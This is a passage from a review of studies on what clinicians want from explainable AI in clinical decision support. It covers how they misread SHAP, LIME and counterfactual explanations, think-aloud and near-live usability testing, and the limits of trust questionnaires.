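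Some requests recur across studies, including one for trends in patient data. The German participants suggested adding normal ranges and trends to the SHAP chart, because a steep rise can matter more than a single value. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. Ten of the 14 asked for useful data such as physiological trends instead of routine facts. One nurse said staff already know that a long hospital stay raises the risk of complications. A standard SHAP chart does not meet the request for trends, because it does not show how the patient has changed over time.

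Clinicians also like having more than one form of explanation. Eight of the German participants wanted a combination, and one suggested showing the SHAP chart by default with the counterfactuals a click away. The 33 physicians surveyed in Wagner and Schlippe's *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) preferred a box around the suspicious area together with a written report. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), clinicians in Bangladesh chose a hybrid explanation of a maternal health risk in 30 of 42 responses. However, only 14 clinicians took part, each answering three times, and all had under five years' experience. They may also have chosen the hybrid because it gave them more and, in a survey, they didn't have to find time to read it during ward work.

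### What to do next

In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that would estimate the risk that a patient's HIV treatment stops suppressing the virus. Sixteen staff at a clinic in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers, tried a mock-up with three patient cases and then gave interviews. They looked first for the amount of virus in the blood and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Because they already judge risk from these numbers, a risk score added little. One clinician wanted "something to intervene on" instead.

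The staff also judged risk by factors that the mock-up mostly left out, such as housing, insurance, and family support. A patient without an address, for example, may have nowhere to receive medication. An explanation can include only the variables that the model uses, so a better explanation method would not have solved this problem. The developers would have had to collect the missing information and rebuild the model.

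Some participants wanted to see how much each factor contributed to a patient's risk so that they could decide what to fix. One imagined a patient with a 67% risk, of which 20 points came from drug use, 15 from previously missed medication and 15 from homelessness. The participant said a social worker might then look for housing. Another would deal with transport first if it made up half of a patient's risk.

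The request is reasonable, but the chart they asked for could mislead them. The mock-up's explanations come from LIME, and LIME contributions, like SHAP values, don't show what causes the risk. If homelessness adds 15 points to the score, finding the patient a home might lower the real risk by much more than that or hardly at all.

Clinicians seem to want explanations that give causes. A news report, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactuals than the physicians. Developers cannot meet the demand for causes by switching to another post hoc method. They could show recommended next steps separately and support them with clinical evidence, so that nobody has to infer a treatment from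 the explanation.

Tonekaboni and colleagues similarly concluded that an explanation is less relevant if it helps a clinician understand the model but doesn't affect her work. For example, highlighting a patient's age is of little use if patients of all ages get the same follow-up.

### What developers supply instead

In the Dutch study *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians what they wanted to know about a model and eight AI experts what clinicians should be told. Both groups then commented on three documents about the same model: a model card, a format meant mainly for developers; Model Facts, a short summary for clinicians inspired by the fact boxes that describe a drug's benefits and risks; and a document that followed TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for research papers.

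The clinicians wanted to know whether their own patient resembled the people in the training data. To judge that, they asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered, and whom the developers had excluded. Of the documents they saw, they liked the first page of Model Facts most and the model card least, but Model Facts left out the size of the training data and the exclusions. They all saw the documents in the same order, which may have affected the ranking.

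The two groups also thought differently about performance. Developers usually report the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still have the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms. For a sepsis alert, a nurse might want to know how many of every 100 alerts are false at the threshold her hospital uses, which she cannot work out from the AUC alone. One AI expert acknowledged that developers often try to maximize the AUC, and suspected that most doctors assume it is the same for every kind of patient.

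The AI experts and clinicians also differed on who should decide when a model applies. The AI experts thought it safest for the software to block predictions for patients outside its intended scope. Some clinicians wanted to judge that for themselves, and one argued that some people in their sixties function like people over 70. Mingels and Penders reanalysed the interviews and described a clinician who would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how a fitter patient might respond to treatment.

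That clinician had in effect made a counterfactual by hand. Trying different inputs is a good way to learn how a model behaves, and it needs no explanation method. But using the result for the patient assumes that a fit 80-year-old has the same prospects as an average 70-year-old, which can't be confirmed with the model. A developer could allow such experiments in a practice mode and keep them out of the patient's record.

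The reanalysis also found that most of the clinicians felt unable to assess an AI system themselves. They relied on developers and on bodies such as expert review boards, and one wanted staged trials like those for new drugs. They were asking for validation, which a better explanation of one output would not provide. However, the interviews were about information on models in general, so it is unsurprising that training data and validation came up often. The two Dutch papers also draw on the same 16 interviews, so their agreement is not independent support.

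### Whether explanation or accuracy matters more

Many clinicians say explanations are essential. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, 88% agreed it was important for AI to explain its diagnosis. All of Haas and colleagues' participants thought explanations made the tool more valuable. The HIV staff whom Wu and colleagues interviewed consistently described explainability as essential for deciding whether and when to rely on a prediction.

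Other studies put accuracy first. *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, a qualitative study, describes accuracy and reliability as the main requirements for health professionals' trust. Six of Rahman and colleagues' 14 participants said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was poor, and then work out what was wrong with the patient.

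Part of this conflict may come from the questions asked. Almost anyone will agree that explanations are important if they don't have to give up anything in return, and the 88% figure does not show how much accuracy those physicians would give up for an explanation.

An AI system can also seem more explainable to clinicians without seeming more trustworthy. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians each rated one of three imagined uses of AI. Average ratings of explainability ranged from 3.92 for a triage system to 4.54 for a system called OncoGuide, but ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence against a link between the two, because the study was so small that it could detect only a large effect.

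Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help clinicians form their first trust in a tool and matter less once they have seen it work. The clinicians in Tonekaboni and colleagues' study also said that continued use would depend on whether the tool was repeatedly right about their own patients, but they named familiar performance measures as important to its initial uptake. Neither study followed anyone over time, although it makes sense that experience would replace explanation. None of Rahman and colleagues' Australian participants reported using AI-driven decision support at work, so their account of how trust would develop was a prediction.

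The Australian study also examined what happens when explanation methods disagree. Participants saw a prototype that predicted, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient would trigger the hospital's early warning score. Two methods each listed three main factors behind the prediction. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that triggered the alarm at the top of its list, while the second left it out. For another patient, both methods listed the sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

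These conflicts did not worry the participants much, provided the alert was accurate. One senior doctor said that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. That attitude is sensible for this kind of alert, because the next step is to examine the patient, whichever factor tops the list. The attitude would be riskier if the explanation affected the choice of treatment. The same doctor would trust the system to list which patients to see first but not to choose a drug or dose.

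But the researchers deliberately chose cases where the prediction was correct. On a ward, nobody knows in advance which alerts are correct, and a strange explanation might be the only sign that one is wrong. The study therefore shows that clinicians can tolerate conflicting explanations of correct alerts, but not how they would react to conflicting explanations of incorrect ones. Three participants said that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

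The findings are more consistent about when clinicians want an explanation, which is when the system's output conflicts with their own judgement. One of the HIV clinicians said she would open the explanation if the system rated a patient as high risk and her own estimate was lower, but probably not if the two matched. The Toronto clinicians wanted to see the main variables especially when the model's output conflicted with their judgement, and Rahman and colleagues expect senior staff to use explanations in much the same way.

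Opening explanations only when they disagree with the model would save doctors time, but it would leave errors they share with the model unchecked. If a doctor and a model both underestimate a patient's risk, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty blood test, the doctor has no reason to open the explanation. Showing explanations only on request, as several participants preferred, would make these errors harder to catch.

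### What clinicians cannot tell an interviewer

Clinicians' stated wants are uncertain evidence of what they will use. People often misjudge their own future behaviour, and experiments with treatment advice have found that clinicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness do not predict whether it changes their decisions. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, 88% of the physicians considered explanations important, yet 50% trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. That figure alone does not show that explanations made them more trusting, but wanting an explanation did not guarantee that they would catch the error.

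The interview studies are also small, and none recruited a random sample of clinicians.

| Study | Participants | How researchers found them | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonekaboni and colleagues | 10 clinicians | One hospital; familiar with machine learning tools | Imagined alerts |
| Rahman and colleagues | 14 doctors and nurses | Clinical collaborators and their contacts | Prototype screens for two patients |
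| Haas and colleagues | 15 cardiovascular staff | Professional networks and referrals | One patient, three static explanations |
| Wu and colleagues | 16 HIV care staff | One clinic | Static mock-up with three patients |
| Mingels and colleagues | 8 clinicians, 8 AI experts | Professional networks and LinkedIn | Three documents about one model |

People who agree to discuss AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The Dutch researchers invited 26 clinicians, and eight took part. Of the 18 who declined, eight said they had no time. Busy clinicians like these may be the least likely to read an explanation on the ward, and the researchers could not find out what they would want from one.

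Not every participant was an enthusiast, though. Eight of the 15 people in the German study had never used AI at work, and the HIV clinic staff did not on average see themselves as early adopters. Staff there who prescribed treatment were more often sceptical, while support and coordination staff tended to express more trust, sometimes without giving detailed reasons.

Rahman and colleagues report that seven of 14 participants raised the need for explanations. The other seven did not necessarily reject them, since the count includes only people who brought the subject up. Tonekaboni and colleagues stopped hearing new ideas about explanations after about ten interviews. This suggests they had covered the main views of similar clinicians at their hospital, but it can't show how common each view is elsewhere.

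A mock-up can also distort opinions of the explanation it presents. Wu and colleagues showed raw output from LIME, which may have confused people who did not know how databases name variables, and their mock-up numbered patients' visits instead of dating them. The staff rated the tool's ease of use 4.33 out of 5 and its decision support and explainability 3.83. Clearer labels and dates might have raised the lower score without any change to the explanation method.

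When clinicians only imagine using an explanation, they also avoid much of what makes explanations hard to use. A clinician in an interview has one patient to consider and most of an hour to talk. She can say she would open the chart whenever she disagreed with the system, but she does not have to do so with seven other patients waiting.

Interviews are better at revealing what a system lacks than at revealing misunderstandings. The HIV staff could say that housing was missing because they deal with its effects every week, but a clinician who has misread a chart usually does not know it. Haas and colleagues discovered that people were reading the counterfactuals as a time series. The researchers would have missed this if they had not shown people a real example and asked what it meant.

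## Think-aloud tests of explanations with clinicians

Researchers use think-aloud tests to detect misreadings like the one Haas and colleagues found with counterfactuals. A clinician does a task with the system and says whatever they are thinking, while a researcher records it. The test needs a prototype but no patients, and a session can take less than 20 minutes.

### How a session works

The theory behind the method comes from cognitive psychology. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. Questions about reasons are riskier, because people who never attended to the cause of their behaviour have to infer it and may be wrong. The paper cites work by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people who explained their own behaviour afterwards identified its causes no more accurately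 than outside observers did.

Researchers therefore record clinicians during the task and ask them to say what they are thinking, not to explain their reasons. Suppose a doctor reads the SHAP chart for the woman with suspected sepsis and says, "Lactate plus 12, so only a bit above normal." The recording shows that the doctor mistook lactate's contribution to the risk score for a measure of how far the lactate level was above normal. If the researcher had waited until the end to ask why the doctor discounted the score, the doctor might have given a sound medical reason that only came to mind when the question was asked.

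Most people are used to explaining themselves to a listener, so they need practice at thinking aloud without explaining. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend warm-up tasks such as multiplying 24 by 36 aloud. A participant doing this properly says fragments like "carry the 2" and "one forty four" and doesn't explain how to multiply. During the real task, the researcher stays neutral and says little except to remind participants to keep talking when they go quiet.

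Talking could change how people think. Ericsson and Simon reviewed dozens of experiments and report that people who merely voice their thoughts go through the same steps as people who work in silence. People who describe and explain their thinking often perform differently, and usually better. In a test of an explanation, a doctor who has to justify her reading of a chart may notice a mistake she would have missed on the ward, making the chart seem easier to understand than it is.

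Afterwards the researchers transcribe the recording and code it, which means labelling each passage by what the speaker was doing. *Clinical decision support system for child and adolescent mental health services* describes three stages of coding. The researchers split the transcript into sentences or clauses and mark the concepts in each, then note how the concepts relate, and then classify the steps of reasoning. If a doctor said, "Lactate's up, but she's had a seizure, so I'd repeat it," they would mark lactate and seizure as concepts, record that the seizure may explain the raised lactate, and code "I'd repeat it" as a plan. Two people often code the same transcript and settle their disagreements, because they may interpret the same remark differently.

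### Misreadings that a questionnaire misses

Many studies measure understanding by asking users whether they understood. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list the statements researchers have used, such as "The barplot with feature contribution is easy to interpret." The doctor who took "+12" to mean 12% above normal would agree with this statement, because she doesn't know she is wrong.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes several misreadings of this kind. A doctor uses a model to predict heart disease, and the SHAP value for the age of a 43-year-old patient is -0.22. She may assume that similar patients of about the same age have similar values, which is false for some models. If she sees a plot of many patients, she may conclude that the values rise steadily with age. She may also take the values as evidence of how age affects the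 heart. She could believe all of this and still find the plot clear.

A better questionnaire would make people interpret the explanation, as Watson and colleagues did with nurses and doctors who read SHAP charts for sepsis. But a think-aloud test can reveal mistakes that the questionnaire's writers didn't think to cover.

Interviews about a design can also fail to reveal that clinicians misread it. In *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Shulha, Hovdebo and colleagues (2024) showed physicians a heatmap over chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19. To keep the map simple, they coloured only the patches that together accounted for 90% of the risk score. The physicians liked this, but their approval doesn't show whether they knew that the uncoloured areas had also contributed to the score, or whether some of them took those areas to be healthy lung.

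### Ten oncologists and a lung cancer model

*Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (Anjara, Janik and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that predicts whether early-stage lung cancer will come back. The system used records of 1,348 patients. It gave example-based explanations by showing, next to each score, the characteristics of two or three earlier patients who had influenced the prediction. The developers thought this would be enough to show how the model worked.

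The researchers invited 20 oncologists at a hospital in Madrid. Eleven agreed, and the researchers later excluded one who had helped to develop the model. The participants first practised thinking aloud about everyday choices, such as which shoes to wear that morning. The researchers told them they wanted thoughts, such as "It is raining outside, so I should not wear white shoes", rather than analysis, such as a remark about why they had picked the brown pair. A one-minute video then introduced the system's goals without describing how it worked internally.

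Each oncologist saw mock screens for two real patients, one straightforward and one complex. For the straightforward patient, the researchers first showed only the score and asked what the oncologist was thinking, then added the explanation and asked again. This order let them separate reactions to the score from reactions to the explanation.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a similar tactic used by a team working on a model that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. The team showed clinicians predictions without explanations and expected this to prompt questions. The clinicians were more interested in comparing the model's prediction with their own judgement than in the technical explanations the developers had assumed they wanted. The developers therefore considered marking the highest-risk parts of a recording so that clinicians could watch them again.

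The Madrid sessions ended with five either-or questions, on whether the system was confusing, overwhelming, incomplete or useful, and whether it was misleading or clear. The researchers also asked whether the oncologists would use it in their current work and recommend it to a colleague.

| Response | Oncologists out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Confused or misled once the explanation appeared | 7 |
| Understood the idea of explaining a score by influential patients | 3 |
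| Overwhelmed by the system | 5 |
| Thought something was missing | 4 |
| Found it useful in its current form | 4 |
| Could not see it fitting into their working day | 6 |
| Would recommend it to a colleague | 3 |

The closing questions could have revealed on their own that the oncologists were confused, but only their recorded thoughts showed what they had misunderstood. One oncologist asked whether the system had compared the patient with the two people on the screen or with a bigger group, and said it would be very difficult to predict a relapse from such a small sample. The oncologist could have read on the screen that the score drew on more than 1,000 patients, but the two on display evidently made a stronger impression, so an explanation meant to support the score made it seem based on very little data.

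The researchers grouped the remarks into five themes. One theme, "concept/execution gap", covered remarks by oncologists who liked the idea of the system but doubted this version of it. Another, "manifestation of process", was about whether the screen showed that a model had done any work. One participant complained that the table only repeated information doctors had entered themselves.

Under "perception of credibility", most participants found the score alone unconvincing, and the examples helped some of them but put others off. One rejected the prediction for the complex patient because the influential patient had received different treatment and surgery. Another found entries like "cardiopathy" too vague because the word could mean a serious condition or a well-controlled irregular heartbeat. "Perception of utility" covered complaints that the system did not help with choosing a treatment.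 The last theme, "frozen vs. dynamic", came from participants who wanted a calculator that would show how the risk changed when they changed the treatment. As with other counterfactuals, a treatment change that lowers the score may not lower the patient's actual risk.

Anjara and colleagues conclude that the think-aloud sessions were more useful than several months of collecting requirements from clinicians. For example, nobody had mentioned during those months how the system should indicate its accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because only two oncologists had taken part in the earlier work, and they had no finished screen to react to. Some of the sessions' benefit probably came from having a prototype.

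The test also had weaknesses. The two screens were static, so the oncologists could not click on an influential patient to find out more. Most of them spoke in English, although they normally work in Spanish, which may have added to the confusion. They also commented on the screens without having to choose a treatment. Other teams set concrete tasks. In *Evaluating the Prototype of a Clinical Decision Support System in Primary Care*, participants entered a fictional patient's data and picked the most plausible of the diagnoses the system proposed. Such a task reveals mistakes that affect a decision, whereas open comments also include opinions about the design.

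The oncologists' caution was reasonable, because the model was right for only 68% of 200 patients it had not seen in training. They weren't reacting to this figure, since the screens didn't show the model's accuracy. A clearer explanation might have made them more willing to follow a model that was often wrong.

The team was also testing its own product, and the inventors of the explanation method co-wrote the paper. This casts more doubt on the praise than on the complaints. All ten participants saw some potential benefit in the system, but they may have been polite because they were talking to colleagues. The developers had no obvious reason to exaggerate how badly their explanation had failed.

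### How many sessions are enough

Ten participants are enough to find a common problem. If a share p of clinicians would misread a chart, the chance that n clinicians chosen independently all read it correctly is (1-p)^n, so the chance of seeing the problem at least once is 1-(1-p)^n.

| Share of clinicians affected | 2 sessions | 5 sessions | 10 sessions | 25 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
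| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | 93% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% | 72% |

A developer needs nine sessions for a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects 30% of clinicians, and 29 sessions if the problem affects 10%. A problem that does not appear in ten sessions could still affect about a quarter of clinicians, because ten sessions would miss a problem that common about 5% of the time.

Some recent tests are smaller than this. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* tested a prototype with explanation displays on five perfusionists, the specialists who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* had ten Italian clinicians rate three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether patients with COVID-19 need to be hospitalized, but only two of them thought aloud. They liked SHAP best because it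 was simple. If 30% of clinicians misread an explanation in the same way, two sessions would miss the problem about half the time.

The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that everyone who has the problem reveals it. If only half of them do, a problem that affects 30% of clinicians will show up in only about 15% of sessions, and the chance of catching it in ten sessions falls from 97% to 80%. The formula also assumes that participants are independent, but the Madrid oncologists worked in one department and met regularly. More sessions also won't reveal that doctors misread negative bars if none of the screens has one.

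Finding a problem takes far fewer participants than measuring how common it is. If an explanation confuses seven out of ten oncologists in a test, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of such clinicians it would confuse is roughly 35% to 93%. Even 35% is bad enough to justify a redesign. But if the new version confused four people out of ten, the developers could not conclude that it was better, because chance could easily produce that difference.

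### Thinking aloud while choosing a treatment

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians each thought aloud on a video call while deciding how to treat four sepsis patients taken from real records. For each patient, they chose whether to start, increase, reduce, stop or make no change to intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The AI advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, a model that sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends the doses that past records link to the best survival in each group.

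Each clinician handled the first patient without AI. They then saw a recommendation with no explanation for the second, one with a SHAP chart for the third, and one with a ranked chart of five possible treatments for the fourth. The researchers picked moments when the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done for similar patients. They coded 12.6 hours of speech and found four patterns.

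| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Showed no sign that it changed any decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and rejected, adjusted or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed it or overrode it completely |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of it in every decision |

One negotiator did not object to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. A study that recorded only agreement and disagreement would have counted this as a rejection. By that measure, the advice seemed to have little effect. Clinicians chose the same treatments as the AI about 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% when they did not, and the explanations made no clear difference.

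The clinicians still rated the advice as more useful with the SHAP chart, by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. Some of that increase may reflect growing familiarity, since everyone saw the displays in the same order. The clinicians rated the cases as harder when they saw the chart of alternatives than when they had no AI.

Their remarks suggest why the SHAP chart did not help more. One clinician could not see why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, would be a reason to give fluids rather than vasopressors, and went against the advice. The chart explained only why the model had put the patient in a particular group, not why it recommended that treatment for the group. Another clinician had assumed that the recommendation depended on the pressure in the large veins near the heart. When the chart did not include it, the clinician spent extra effort guessing where the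 advice had come from.

Other obstacles were unrelated to the explanations. The model sometimes recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven participants said they would want to examine the patient, for instance with ultrasound, before deciding how much fluid to give.

The "ignore" label needs careful interpretation because it depends on what people said aloud. In three of that group's 21 decisions with AI, the clinician never mentioned the recommendation. They might have dismissed it, overlooked it, or let it influence them without noticing. Ericsson and Simon accept that spoken thoughts are an incomplete record, and Anjara and colleagues add that people may stop talking when a task takes up all their attention. A doctor could therefore fall silent just when a chart confuses her. Recording where participants look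 would at least show whether they had looked at the recommendation.

The same research group later coded individual thoughts instead of sorting clinicians into types. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors training in intensive care to work through four complex sepsis cases, three with an AI display and one without. The researchers identified eleven ways the displays influenced the doctors' reasoning. One display, much like an ordinary explanation, listed features the patient shared with similar patients. The researchers saw no sign that this list influenced any of the doctors.

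A list of the patient's unusual features did affect the doctors' reasoning. For one woman, it flagged a history of heart valve disease, although her latest scan showed none. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag looked for more evidence about her heart, decided that the disease had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. This fits what participants in the study by Haas and colleagues said about explanations that contained only what they already knew.

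Merely mentioning an option on the screen could also influence doctors. For a patient with signs of excess fluid, 12 of the 19 doctors whose screen mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) considered giving them, compared with only one of the six who saw no AI. The comparison group was small, but the gap suggests that developers should test everything on the screen, including parts they don't regard as an explanation.

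*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* departs from Ericsson and Simon's method by having participants explain their reasoning as if to a trainee shadowing them. Hospital doctors often do this, and it probably produced fuller transcripts. But this kind of explaining tends to change how people think, so the doctors may have examined the displays more carefully than they would at work. If so, the list of shared features did even worse than it seems, since it had no visible influence even with this extra attention.

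### Explanations written by language models

There is less published think-aloud evidence on written explanations. *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026) describes a tool that screens for cognitive impairment by analysing speech and uses prompts to generate a written interpretation of each result. Three primary care physicians and two neurologists thought aloud while using it and filled in a standard usability questionnaire. With only two neurologists, the test could easily miss a problem specific to neurology.

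Two other physicians had already judged the clinical validity of the interpretations, but only for patients whom the model had classified correctly. A fluent explanation of a wrong result is more worrying. A think-aloud test could include several such explanations, so that the researcher could hear whether the doctor noticed anything odd or talked herself into agreeing.

Researchers studying how doctors use chatbots have more often looked at what doctors type. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* combined interviews with chat logs from two trials and identified four habits: pasting in the whole case, pasting parts of it, writing a summary, and typing short queries. No habit was associated with higher scores on the cases, and the study suggests that how doctors interpret the answers may matter more, which chat logs reveal little about. If a doctor thought aloud while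 reading a chatbot's explanation, researchers could find out which statements she checked against the record and which she skipped.

### Simulations closer to real work

In an ordinary think-aloud session, the participant follows a script, with one screen to look at and no other patients waiting. Li, Kannry and colleagues, in *Integrating usability testing and think-aloud protocol analysis with "near-live" clinical simulations*, called such tests useful but incomplete, and combined them with simulations that imitate the clinical workflow more closely. Richardson, Mishuris and colleagues (2017), in *"Think aloud" and "Near live" usability testing*, used both methods on two tools that estimated the risk of strep throat or pneumonia. Thinking aloud mainly helped them make the tools easier to use, while the near-live sessions were better at revealing key barriers.

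Matthiesen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021), in *Clinician Preimplementation Perspectives of a Decision-Support Tool*, ran a near-live test of predictions shown with explanations. Their model used data from implanted defibrillators to predict dangerous heart rhythms over the next 30 days. It displayed the risk and up to five factors, identified with LIME, that raised or lowered it. Seven heart rhythm specialists in Copenhagen each reviewed five past patients. For each patient, they first decided what to do and explained why, then received the prediction on paper and gave their reactions.

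The prediction changed one of 35 decisions, but the specialists said that it had supported their decision in 23 cases and that the display of factors had in 21. One said that his decision was the same but had a much better basis. Such reassurance may be useful to a doctor, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong prediction would also provide it.

The test could not distinguish these because all five predictions were correct. Sivaraman and colleagues had a different problem in 2023 because nobody knew for certain which treatment was best for their sepsis patients. To find out whether an explanation makes decisions more accurate, researchers need cases with known answers, some wrong predictions, and a comparison with clinicians who see the same predictions without the explanation.

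The Copenhagen test also did not reproduce the pressure of a busy clinic. Sessions averaged an hour and 47 minutes, and the patients existed only on paper. More realism would make thinking aloud harder. Ericsson and Simon point out that doctors who voiced every possible diagnosis during an examination would often frighten or confuse their patients.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians talked to a patient played by a language model while an AI assistant suggested diagnoses, some of them wrong. The researchers measured how accurate the physicians' own diagnoses were. A doctor cannot hold that conversation and think aloud at the same time. Researchers could play her a recording afterwards and ask what she had been thinking, but she would be relying on memory and might give reasons she didn't have at the time.

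## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers comparing two versions of an explanation can measure trust by asking clinicians to rate the system, or reliance by recording changes in their decisions. Ratings are easier to collect, and many studies collect only those. But a doctor may follow a system she doesn't trust because she has no better option, or trust it in general and overrule it for a particular patient.

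### Trust questionnaires

The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most often is more than 25 years old. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998) for automated systems in general. The version published in 2000 has 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", which users rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

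The questionnaire's developers grouped words that people connect with trust, then turned them into statements. *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert-reviewed entry in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of questionnaires, points out that they did not report how they did this and may never have tested the statements. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues) found that answers lean towards positive ratings. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that clinicians trust a system, though a difference between two groups can still be informative.

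It is also unclear whether trust and distrust belong on one scale. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), von Felten, Aeschbach and colleagues tested the questionnaire for AI in an experiment with 1,485 people, comparing a one-factor model with a two-factor model. The difference matters if a doctor is confident in a sepsis alert for most patients but wary of it for those with weak immune systems. A single scale might give her about the same middling score as a colleague who has no opinion.

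Robert Hoffman and colleagues reviewed the older questionnaires in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) and developed a trust scale for systems that come with explanations. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) describes this scale as still largely an adaptation of the one by Jian and colleagues. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues drew on Hoffman's work in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), a study in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images and rated statements such as "I trust the algorithm" and "I distrust the algorithm" from 1 to 5.

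Researchers often defend a questionnaire by reporting Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer its questions. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measured trust with four statements and got a high alpha of 0.89. But two of the statements were "I think I can trust the AI" and "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy". People will answer such similar statements in much the same way, so the high alpha doesn't show that the ratings predict how people behave.

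*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its advice, and found only a moderate positive correlation (0.43). The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to give lower ratings, while those who made more use of the explanations gave higher ones. A low rating may therefore come from a careful user, and a developer who tried to raise it could discourage people from checking.

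### What studies of clinicians' trust have found

In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) looked for studies that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust in AI. They screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found ten that qualified. Five reported that explanations increased trust, and two reported that explanations could increase or reduce it. The other three found no effect, although elsewhere in the paper the reviewers describe one of these as inconclusive. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten studies.

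The five positive results support explanations less strongly than they appear to, because the studies measured such different things. Researchers used rating scales with five, six, seven or ten points, and some relied on interviews. One team treated radiologists' confidence in their own readings of knee images as a sign of trust in the AI. Another did not clearly report how it measured trust or how many clinicians took part.

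In the largest study, a survey of 295 doctors in Taiwan, those who found the AI's results more explainable were also more inclined to trust it, but this may be because doctors who like AI rate it well on everything. In another study, about 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. To answer, they had to identify the cause of their own attitude, and Ericsson and Simon warned that people do this poorly.

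None of the ten studies assessed how much trust the system deserved, so they cannot show whether an increase in trust was an improvement. If a model is wrong for a third of patients, an explanation that makes doctors more sceptical of it may be useful.

### Rating the explanation itself

In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) proposed a questionnaire about the explanation instead of the whole system. In their System Causability Scale, users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), such as "I did not need support to understand the explanations" and "I could change the level of detail on demand". The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. As an illustration, a doctor in Ottawa rated a well-known heart disease risk calculator. The doctor's ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86.

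The scores are easy to misread because someone who strongly disagrees with every statement still gets 0.2, and someone neutral throughout gets 0.6. All ten statements are favourable, so a participant who agrees with everything out of politeness produces an excellent score. The System Usability Scale, the older questionnaire on which Holzinger and colleagues modelled theirs, reduces this problem by alternating favourable and unfavourable statements.

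*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as an average score on Holzinger and colleagues' scale. The figure seems to come from the usability scale, on which 68 out of 100 is average. Holzinger and colleagues give no average for their own scale, and the usability average doesn't carry over because only the usability scale starts at zero. Ratings as favourable as those behind a 68 on the usability scale would score about 0.74 on theirs.

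Doctors who misunderstand an explanation may give it a higher score on the statement "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality." A doctor who mistook SHAP values for causes of the illness would agree strongly, while one who read the chart correctly might disagree. Interviews about the wording could reveal this problem. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, interviewed users in this way when they translated the scale into Italian.

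### Asking users to predict the model

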